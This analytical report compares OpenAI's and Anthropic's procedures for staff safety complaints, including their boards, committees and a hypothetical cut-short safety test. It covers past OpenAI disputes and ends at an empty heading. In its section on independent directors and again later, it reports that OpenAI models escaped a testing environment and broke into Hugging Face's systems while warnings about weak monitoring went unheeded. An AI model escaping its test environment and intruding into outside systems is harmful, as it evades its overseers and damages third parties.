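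A company's subject experts on a biological weapons test are likely to be the people who designed it, ran it or relied on its results, and OpenAI does not promise to exclude them. Escalation to the SAG has the same weakness, because the SAG may already have advised management on the launch. Of the three destinations, only the SSC is part of the board.

Even so, the 2026 policy improves on the old one. In 2024, OpenAI referred concerns about business decisions, expressly including product launches, to the teams responsible for those decisions. An employee who thought a launch was reckless could therefore expect the complaint to reach the people planning it. Compliance now reads the complaint first and can send it to people senior to the launch team.

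OpenAI also advises employees who disagree with a decision to ask whether it had good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate behind it. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is a fair description of working life, but the advice is less useful to a junior engineer who was not part of the discussion and cannot know what the executives intended or how they reasoned.

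### What "impartial" means in the European appendix

An appendix to OpenAI's policy covers European Union countries where the company has at least 50 employees. It names Compliance as the "impartial function" that oversees how the company receives and follows up reports. It also gives staff in those countries firmer rights. They can ask for a meeting with Compliance, and OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity to anyone except authorised personnel without the reporter's consent, unless the law requires it.

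Impartiality concerns a reviewer's attitude, and Compliance may well be impartial, but the appendix doesn't cover who appoints the head of Compliance, who can dismiss them or who sets their pay. AIWI found the main policy similarly unclear about how independent Compliance is of the legal team, HR and the executives. Lord Hope gave no weight to the Westminster auditor's assurances that he was unbiased, and the appendix's description of Compliance as impartial deserves about as little until OpenAI publishes these arrangements.

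Moving the work to Compliance was still worthwhile, because a compliance officer at least has a recognised duty to find out whether the company is obeying its rules. The 2024 policy required employees with questions to contact the legal team, whose professional duty is to protect the company.

### How anonymous is an anonymous report?

OpenAI introduced its Integrity Line in April 2024, and it operates around the clock. Compliance manages the line and can send questions to people who file reports without learning who they are. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify them. They can refuse if Compliance asks for a meeting.

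This protects against technical tracing but not against guesswork. In the invented example, only a few people know that the test stopped on the fourth day, and one of them was running it. The safety officer could probably guess who wrote the complaint from a summary alone. If the complainant left out the details that identify her, her report might fall under another of OpenAI's rules, that the company may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague.

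OpenAI's 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously. The 2026 policy omits this ban, though the omission may have been accidental. Trying to identify someone who made a report in order to punish them would still be retaliation. OpenAI could easily restore the ban, and it should, because software can't stop staff from guessing who made a report.

Anonymity protects a complainant best when many people could have written the complaint. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and promises to share the full, unredacted text with at least 200 employees. The company presents this as a transparency measure, but it also helps protect anonymous complainants. If one of these employees complained anonymously that a Risk Report misstated a test result, there would be at least 200 people who could have written it.

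Anonymity also makes retaliation harder to prove. If the company later dismisses someone who complained anonymously, they will have to show that it knew or suspected the complaint was theirs.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's staff have three main channels for safety concerns, according to the July 2026 version of its Transparency Hub, a web page about the company's practices. One is an emergency system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to do harm. Another is a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The third is an anonymous channel for reporting that the company may have violated its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

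Two documents govern complaints about the RSP. One is a policy on reporting noncompliance and preventing retaliation, which Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic revised it internally in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. The revision added reporting channels and, according to Anthropic, a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. An employee who is unsure whether a missed test broke the rules can now ask without accusing anyone. However, a discouraging answer could end the matter before there is a formal report to record.

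The other document is section 4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP, is central to both. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, held the post in December 2025. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and receives and addresses reports that the company has broken the policy. The RSO and the chief executive together make the final decision on whether a Risk Report is adequate and on the plans that follow from it.

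This arrangement is good for some complaints. If a team has forgotten to run a required test, the RSO knows the rule and has both the authority and good reason to enforce it. But the RSO will have approved most of the decisions that would draw serious complaints. The safety officer in the invented example has nearly the same job.

Anthropic now lets staff choose who receives a report, and the choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. It also promises to investigate promptly, take corrective action if the report proves correct, and document the report and the findings. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board and may also tell the public.

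The board also gets quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". This is probably the best provision in either company's documents, because complaints that management wrongly rejects tend to go no further, and a director who sees one on a list can ask what happened. How much the provision achieves depends on how detailed the updates are. If they gave only the number of reports and the number upheld, a director would not have much to ask about.

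A quarter is also a long time in this industry. The board is told promptly only about complaints that someone has found to be correct, so if the investigator wrongly rejects one, the board may not hear of it for almost three months. The model could have been on sale for most of that time.

### What counts as noncompliance at Anthropic

Employees can use the procedure only to report a broken rule, and the current RSP contains fewer firm rules than a reader might expect. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations if other companies don't. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals and "not hard commitments". An employee who thinks the company has missed one of these goals may therefore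 have a strong safety complaint but no violation to report.

Some of the firm rules are also flexible. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic promises either to follow the description or to track and report noteworthy deviations. A team could weaken a safeguard without breaking the policy, as long as Anthropic later disclosed the change and the weakening did not both last and significantly increase the risk.

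Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California Senate Bill 53. Breaching it is more serious legally than breaching the RSP, which is voluntary, because the state can seek penalties. The Transparency Hub describes the anonymous channel as one for RSP violations and mentions no equivalent for the Frontier Compliance Framework, so outsiders know less about how Anthropic would hear a complaint under that framework. Anthropic may well provide a channel for these complaints. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that the company handles misconduct unrelated to the RSP under other policies, which were not public at the time.

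### Who hears a complaint about the RSO?

According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Anthropic's noncompliance policy, as first published, normally sent reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), but sent reports about the RSO's own conduct to the company's president. This kept those complaints from the person they concerned but left them with a senior executive. Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy goes further by requiring that at least one recipient of a report about the RSO's conduct be a board member.

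This is an improvement, but it has gaps. Anthropic does not require the board member to come from outside management, so an executive who also sits on the board could receive the report. A director must get the report, but section 4 does not say who then investigates it or who decides. There is also no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who shares the RSO's responsibility for approving Risk Reports. An employee who thinks the two of them approved a dangerous plan could take the complaint to a different executive, who may well work for the chief executive.

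Somebody also has to decide whether a report concerns the RSO. If an employee complains that a project team cut a test short but doesn't mention that the RSO accepted the result, the complaint will appear to be only about the team.

Anthropic has a strict conflict-of-interest rule for the outside experts it hires to review a Risk Report. Their organisation, the individuals doing the work and everyone above those individuals in the reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and none of these people may have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at the company. Section 4 sets no comparable standard for the people who hear complaints from staff. It requires only that staff can choose an executive who does not report to the RSO, and that a board member receives any report about the RSO. Few executives could meet the standard for outside experts, and it would be unreasonable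 to expect them to.

Anthropic also commissions an outside review of its compliance with the RSP about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were right. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had investigated a complaint and told the board about it, but would not reopen the complaint.

### The invented example under both procedures

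Suppose the engineer whose ten-day test ended on the fourth day worked under each of these procedures in turn, and the company's policy firmly committed it to the test. At Anthropic, the safety officer who approved the launch would be the RSO.

| Stage | OpenAI, as misconduct | OpenAI, as a safety concern | Anthropic, under the RSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Manager, Compliance, HR, legal team, security or hotline | Compliance or hotline | RSO or another executive, plus a board member if the report is about the RSO |
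| Triage | The company, after a conflict check | Compliance, with subject experts | Unclear |
| Investigation | Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | No formal investigation | RSO by default |
| Decision | Investigator or "appropriate team", with a manager agreeing the outcome | Existing decision-makers, unless Compliance escalates | Unclear if the report is about the RSO |
| Remedy | Manager | Whoever ends up with the decision | The company, with no person named |
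| Appeal | None in the policy | None in the policy | None in section 4, though the board hears of rejected reports |

At OpenAI, she would first have to choose a column, and the choice depends on whether she accuses the project managers of breaking the ten-day rule on purpose. She has a strong reason to accuse them, because the accusation gets her an investigator, interviews and a deadline. This incentive is unfortunate because the company wants its staff to disagree politely.

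If her complaint were handled as a misconduct case, it would probably go well at first. The conflict check should keep the safety officer out of the investigation, and the investigator would see from the logs that the test had stopped early. The investigator would then need to find an appropriate manager. If that manager were the safety officer or the head of the project, the case would go back to someone who had wanted the launch.

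If the complaint were treated as a safety concern, Compliance would decide whether to send it to the SSC. A cautious reviewer would do so after seeing that the officer had decided without six days of results. A hurried reviewer would see that the company's designated safety officer had considered the test and approved the launch, and could easily conclude that the right person had made the decision.

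At Anthropic, her best option would be to name the RSO in her report, so that a director had to receive it, and to send it to a different executive as well. Suppose this executive agreed with her, but the RSO interpreted the policy as allowing a shorter test when the early results were clean. Interpreting the policy is part of the RSO's job. The executive could disagree, but section 4 provides no way to resolve the disagreement.

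Neither procedure pauses a launch while a complaint is reviewed. If the launch were a week away when she made her report, OpenAI could give her the promised update 30 days later and still be on time, but the model would already have been public for 23 days. The company could have run the missing six days of testing five times in those 30 days. A rule that paused a launch whenever anyone complained would be open to abuse. Either company could instead let the person who receives a report order a short delay while someone checks the logs, but neither company's published procedure provides for this.

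If her manager then took her off the testing team, OpenAI would treat her complaint about it as an allegation of misconduct, which means a proper investigation. Its definition of retaliation is broad and includes reducing someone's responsibilities or isolating them. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how managers accused of retaliation very often describe what they did. Anthropic promises in the RSP to protect people who report concerns from retaliation. AIWI noted that Anthropic's December 2025 noncompliance policy also described raising such concerns internally as legally protected, but could not tell which law Anthropic meant.

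### Figures on how the channels work in practice

All of this comes from what the companies have written, and a well-drafted procedure can work badly. Figures on how many complaints each channel receives and what becomes of them would be the obvious check, but almost none are public.

Transformer reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had not committed to publishing statistics on the use of its channels or the outcomes. The policy OpenAI issued a month later contains no such commitment, and AIWI found nothing in it about regular reports to the board, employees or the public. Anthropic has gone somewhat further. In its noncompliance policy, it promised to monitor compliance through internal and external reviews, and AIWI says the company informally shared some information about usage during a review of the RSP with METR. But the regular updates in section 4 go to the board, and Anthropic has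 not promised to publish them.

AIWI suggests that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the reporters were. For OpenAI, the most revealing numbers would be how many safety concerns Compliance closed on the grounds that the right people had already made the decision, and how many it sent to the SSC. If Compliance had received 50 concerns and escalated none, employees would want to know that before submitting another.

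Such figures can be ambiguous. A company may receive no complaints because it has no problems or because nobody trusts the channel. A high share of anonymous reports could mean that the hotline works well or that staff are afraid to give their names. When totals are very small, publishing a breakdown might also identify someone. Publishing annual totals with a sentence or two on each type of outcome would avoid most of that risk.

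### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Much less is known about the other developers. AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. In December 2025 it said that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral had published either nothing or only fragments. In January 2026 it listed the first three as companies that had yet to publish their policies.

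*OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, an article in The Information, reports that one company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. The article does not identify the company.

Microsoft, which was not among the six developers that AIWI counted, has an internal route for employees to raise concerns about how people use its technology. Most of the complaints considered here are about a different subject, since a model can be too dangerous to release before anyone uses it, and customers can misuse even a product that passed every safety test.

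A company that has not published a policy may still have one, and its employees may be able to read it. AIWI thinks it unlikely that the unpublished systems are stronger than OpenAI's. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because a large company with long experience of compliance work could have a good procedure and a secretive legal department. Even if the procedure is good, secrecy prevents someone deciding whether to work there from finding out who would hear a complaint, and prevents outsiders from pointing out if complaints go to the wrong person.

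## Can a board safety committee or trust hear complaints fairly?

Employees who do not trust management with a complaint may want to take it above management. At OpenAI, Compliance can send a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and at Anthropic a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) must reach a board member. Directors have an advantage over executives because they do not run the launches and can overrule the people who do. But companies created these bodies to oversee models and strategy, which is a different job from hearing an employee's case against the company.

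### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, a few weeks after it disbanded a team working on AI safety. Fortune (2024) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, would lead it. SiliconANGLE (2024) listed nine members: Altman, three other directors and five engineering executives. Six of the nine therefore worked for the company, so an employee who complained about a launch would have been complaining to some of the people in charge of it.

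In September 2024 OpenAI rebuilt the committee without company executives. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists four members: Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together with the full board, they could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. Company leaders would brief them on test results.

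The SSC's present position dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company by appointing and removing its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change, and each obtained promises before agreeing not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the terms that matter most for complaints:

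- The SSC belongs to the Foundation, and a contract gives it a right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings, and receives the safety information that the company's directors get.
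- On safety and security issues, SSC members and company directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- OpenAI must tell the Attorney General before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority.

Delaware's terms are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that within a year at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC chair, would not sit on the company's board.

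Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter thought the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements still make those powers harder to take away. Before them, OpenAI's board could presumably have weakened the committee quietly. Now it has to warn a public authority first, and neither side can end the California agreement without the other's consent.

The memorandum does little for employees directly. It does not mention their complaints, and its terms apply only to the state and OpenAI. If the SSC ignored an employee's report, she could tell the Attorney General, but she would probably lack standing to enforce the agreement herself.

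### Who sits on the SSC

Kolter is still chair. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the committee. The OpenAI Foundation made him one of its directors and a non-voting observer on the company's board. Shortly before that, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, had found that Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company. Any SSC member other than Kolter and Christiano therefore probably sits on both boards. Such a member might help set launch plans as a company director and then, as an SSC member, consider whether a launch was safe.

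Christiano's arrival appears to meet Delaware's condition. California's version requires one more "current" Foundation director to give up their company seat, and "current" could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo's company, Quora, runs a chatbot app called Poe that has offered OpenAI's models. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined OpenAI's boards. According to Not For Private Gain, both men's companies are such significant customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. Neither man is known to be on the SSC, but both sit with Altman on the Foundation board, which created the SSC and defines its powers.

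Christiano's tie comes instead from his job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Its predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, agreed in 2024 to collaborate with OpenAI on research. If an employee complained that OpenAI had misled the government's testers, Christiano would be connected to both sides and ought to recuse himself.

He also has strong public views. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three. A fair-minded observer probably would not call this bias, at least if the complaint was that a team had skipped a test, since a general opinion about AI has little bearing on what the logs contain. An executive defending a launch could object with more force if the complaint was that a model is too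 dangerous to release, but anyone qualified to judge that question is likely to have an opinion about AI risk already.

### Has the SSC ever stopped anything?

In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control over the business "illusory". He argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

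In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback. This is a decent answer to Weissman, although the public does not know when the delays happened, how long they lasted, why the SSC wanted them, or whether an employee's complaint prompted any of them. It is also telling that this information came out through testimony in a trial.

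### The Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council

Unlike the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) sits below OpenAI's top management. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as a group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the SSC oversees those decisions. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its obligations in California and the European Union, the group's advice also informs the written justification for accepting a model's remaining risks.

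SAG members probably understand the models better than most directors, so they would be useful as expert witnesses, but they would be poor judges of a complaint about a launch they had recommended. Even if they had opposed the launch and leadership had overruled them, they could help the employee only by repeating their advice.

Little is public about OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addresses it alongside the SSC and the SAG as a body with oversight of safety. Neither the California memorandum nor the *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions it. The council may be influential, but nothing published gives an employee reason to expect it to hear a complaint.

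### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic placed its independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), outside the board. When it announced the trust in September 2023, it said the five trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would elect some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

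This design does well on appointment and money. Anthropic executives cannot dismiss a trustee, and trustees do not gain financially when a model launches on time. If the company pays trustees for their work, that is a small concern as long as the fee does not depend on results. One-year terms are less reassuring because a trustee who upsets people may not be reappointed, but the other trustees make that decision.

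Two of the first five trustees left within months. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led. His departure is a good example of dealing with a conflict before it affects a decision. Christiano left in April 2024 for a job at the AI Safety Institute, but he now sits on the SSC while working at the institute's successor.

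The LTBT has no evident role in individual complaints. Section 4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy does not guarantee that any report reaches the trustees. The trustees' main power is to choose directors. They cannot give the engineer back her job or order her team to finish a ten-day test, and replacing a director would be a slow and indirect way to achieve either. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

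The trust could help more modestly through the directors it elects. It has put outsiders on the board, including Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic could require that complaints about the RSO go to a director elected by the trust, so that an executive with a board seat could no longer be the only director to receive them.

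### Councils at Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft have internal councils on responsible AI, but senior executives lead them. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, has co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council. In April 2025, the company described a separate AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, have led its Responsible AI Council.

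These councils are more like the SAG than the SSC. Their seniority helps when a complaint is about a junior team, because they can get the problem fixed quickly. But an employee who objects to a decision by the company's leaders would be taking the complaint back to those leaders.

### The checklist applied

| Point | SSC (OpenAI) | SAG (OpenAI) | LTBT (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Foundation board, which includes the chief executive | The company | Existing trustees, for one-year terms |
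| Removal | Probably the Foundation board | Management can dismiss or reassign members | Other trustees can decline to re-elect |
| Pay and equity | Must ignore shareholders' interests on safety, but at least one 2024 member had a business tie | Salaries from OpenAI, and probably equity | No financial stake in Anthropic |
| Reporting line | Foundation board | OpenAI's leadership | Outside management |
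| Access to evidence | Chair gets the company board's safety information, but the committee has no known staff | Good, through members' daily work | None known for complaints |
| Power to decide | Can halt a release; no known power over dismissals | Can only recommend | Elects directors; cannot decide a complaint |
| Publication | No known duty to publish decisions on complaints | None known | None known |
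| Appeal | None known for the employee | Leadership decides, with SSC oversight | None known |

Almost every entry for the Mission Advisory Council would be "not public". The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is more independent than the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) but cannot act on a complaint, so the case for relying on these bodies depends mainly on the SSC.

### Are independent directors enough?

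There is a good case for having independent directors hear complaints. A director with no executive job does not need the chief executive's approval to keep a salary or win a promotion. Directors also have legal duties, and at OpenAI they must put the mission first on safety issues. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release and already keeps track of the company's models, so it might respond to a complaint within days.

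But directors have to find out what happened before they can judge it. Under OpenAI's 2024 arrangements, company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on safety tests. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

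A security incident in the summer of 2026 shows why this dependence is risky. OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed this kind of testing on 7 July. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. A committee that heard only from the managers who resumed the tests would have heard mainly their reasons for doing so.

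The SSC does have other sources of information. Under the California memorandum, the Foundation can call on the company's staff and resources, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what it reasonably needs. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, including METR, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The SSC could ask them for their account. Complaints also provide facts that management did not select, so a committee that relies on briefings has a strong reason to welcome them.

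The SSC's power over launches creates another difficulty, because it makes the committee partly responsible for every launch it allows. Suppose the committee in the invented example approved the launch after reading a summary of the biological weapons test. If the summary left out that the test had stopped on the fourth day, the directors would have good reason to side with the engineer, since the managers had misled them too. If the summary included this and they approved the launch anyway, they would be reviewing their own decision, just as the safety officer was. The engineer would have to decide whether to trust the directors without knowing which had happened.

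Directors' legal duties give limited protection to an employee who complains. OpenAI Foundation directors owe loyalty and care to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it serves, and those who also sit on the company's board have duties to the company. None of these is a duty to give the employee a fair hearing. The rule that directors consider only the mission applies to "safety and security issues", a phrase that OpenAI has not publicly defined. A complaint about a skipped safety test surely qualifies, but the company could argue that a dismissal is an employment matter, and the rule would then not stop directors from considering money.

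Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's share in the company at close to $200 billion, so a scandal that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would cost the Foundation about $2 billion. That money is for charity and no director would pocket it, but the mayor in *Tumey* had a similar motive when he convicted people partly to keep his village's finances in order.

The SSC's mandate is to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models, so it is much better suited to complaints about that work than to complaints about retaliation. If an engineer reports that a test is unfinished, the directors can check the records and order the company to finish it, without a formal hearing. To decide a retaliation complaint fairly, they would have to show the employee the company's reasons for dismissing her, let her answer them, and question the managers involved. No published procedure requires the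 SSC to do this, and there is no sign that it could reinstate her if she won.

### Separate lawyers, recusal and a member in reserve

OpenAI could repair several of these faults without creating a new body. The SSC could hire its own lawyers and investigators for serious complaints. A lawyer defending the company's decision to fire someone cannot also give the SSC disinterested advice on whether the firing was retaliation. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel, but the answer is not public. Under the California memorandum, the company's Chief Compliance Officer helps train directors in their duties. That is fine as general education, but the officer should not advise the SSC on a complaint that Compliance has already closed.

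Recusal is harder on a small committee, because if everyone who approved a launch had to withdraw from complaints about it, there might be nobody left to hear them. The SSC could adapt the Wisconsin medical board's solution by keeping one member out of each launch approval, so that this member could hear any complaints about the launch.

Kolter and Christiano are the obvious candidates to hear complaints because neither is a director of the company. But they probably also know the most about AI safety of the SSC's members, so without them the committee would be less competent at deciding whether to approve launches. They could take turns, with one helping to decide on a launch while the other stayed out of the decision in order to hear complaints about it. This would work reasonably well for a complaint about a test that was cut short, because a single expert with access to the logs could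 reach an answer before the launch date. A dismissed employee has less need for an AI expert or a quick answer, so OpenAI would lose little by letting someone outside the company hear her case.

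## What happened when OpenAI investigated disputes about its own conduct?

OpenAI has had to investigate its own conduct several times since 2023. The best-documented cases are the removal and return of chief executive Sam Altman, the 2024 dismissal of researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the October 2026 dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

No neutral body has published findings on any of these disputes, so much of what follows compares one side's word with the other's. OpenAI's disputes are unusually well known because former employees spoke publicly and Elon Musk's lawsuit made directors and executives testify under oath. Another developer could have handled its disputes worse and kept them quiet. Nobody can tell from these cases how often internal reviews go wrong, at OpenAI or anywhere else.

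### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him gave up their seats. Bret Taylor, now OpenAI's chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board under the deal for his return.

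The dispute had begun as something close to an internal complaint. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He sent it in a disappearing message to the directors who did not work for the company, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. Much of his evidence came from another executive, Mira Murati, and he conceded that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned.

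Sutskever was a co-founder with a vote on the board, and even he was afraid to complain openly. But because he complained in secret, the directors acted on evidence that was partly second-hand, and Altman had no chance to answer it.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024. The firm had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions:

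- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to his removal.
- The old board's public explanation had accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision had not arisen from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.
- The old board had acted too quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
- The board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

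The board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat on the same day. It also announced the anonymous staff hotline that became the Integrity Line.

The summary is less favourable to Altman than the headlines suggested. The firm did not conclude that the old board had invented its reasons for firing him, and OpenAI published nothing on whether he had been candid with the directors.

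The finding about safety is also narrower than it looks. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Her account and the finding could both be true, because a board can lose trust in an executive over what he told it about safety without believing that any particular product is dangerous. But an employee worried about safety would care a great deal about the difference, and would need the evidence to judge it.

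The evidence has never become public. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that, according to people involved, WilmerHale had briefed Taylor and Summers orally and produced no written report. Some people close to the inquiry thought it had been designed to limit transparency. A company can have an ordinary legal reason to avoid a written report, since an opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain it, and Musk had first sued OpenAI a week before the announcement. Still, without a written report, later directors would have had to rely on what Taylor and Summers remembered of the lawyers' briefing.

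The review was more independent than anything in the other cases below, because WilmerHale had no part in the events and Taylor and Summers had not been on the board when they happened. But the two directors owed their seats to the same settlement that returned Altman to his job, and they would have remembered what happened the last time a board removed him. What they stood to lose by finding against Altman, *k* in the earlier calculation, was enormous, because it might have meant losing most of the staff. They may have reached the right answer anyway, but OpenAI never had to prove the committee's independence to a judge, as Zapata and Oracle did.

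### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

About a month after the review ended, The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which developed ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The report described him as an ally of Sutskever. Much less is known about Izmailov's case.

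Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a podcast interview in June 2024. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop spies, particularly Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research secrets. After what he called a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. According to *OpenAI #8*, thezvi's blog post about the interview, he said that HR officially warned him for doing so and told him that his worry about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. In interviews before his dismissal, he was asked about his views on safety, his team's loyalty to the company and what he had done while the board was removing Altman.

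OpenAI's main stated reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He disputed that this was a serious breach. According to the same post, he also said the company told him it was dismissing him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised, but that they "did not lead to his separation". It added that, before he joined, it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it. This is hard to reconcile with his account of why he went to the board, unless the two sides meant different incidents.

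If Aschenbrenner is right, the leak gave OpenAI a reason to discipline him, and the memo raised the penalty to dismissal. Retaliation cases often have mixed causes like these, which makes them hard for an outsider to judge from public statements. The employer can cite a real breach of the rules, while the employee can name colleagues who did the same thing and kept their jobs.

Part of this dispute should be easy to settle. A formal HR warning over the memo would normally leave a record, so an investigator with access to his personnel file could probably find out within an hour whether HR issued one. As far as is publicly known, nobody outside OpenAI has checked.

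The case also suggests that access to the board does not solve the problem. He says he got into trouble for reaching the directors, the people an employee should most want to reach. OpenAI's current *Raising Concerns Policy* does not list any director among the recipients of misconduct reports. An employee who sent a memo straight to the board today would not be using one of the policy's listed routes, but might still have a good claim to protection under its broad ban on retaliation.

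### A warning before the Hugging Face breach

In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about a safety complaint from two OpenAI employees. According to the letter, the employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, and the lawmakers took their account from The New York Times.

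If the account is accurate, the people who wanted to meet the schedule received, considered and rejected the complaint, and no independent person is known to have taken part. The people who rejected it may well have listened carefully and thought the monitoring was not worth the delay.

Some evidence supports the employees' view. At the end of October, OpenAI said that its new monitoring systems had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Catching a breach in a replay is easier than catching it live, because the engineers who build the monitors know what kind of behaviour to look for. But 30 hours would have been plenty of time for someone to stop the test.

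The lawmakers also objected that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August. Without the press report, they might never have learned that anyone had complained.

### The dismissals of October 2026

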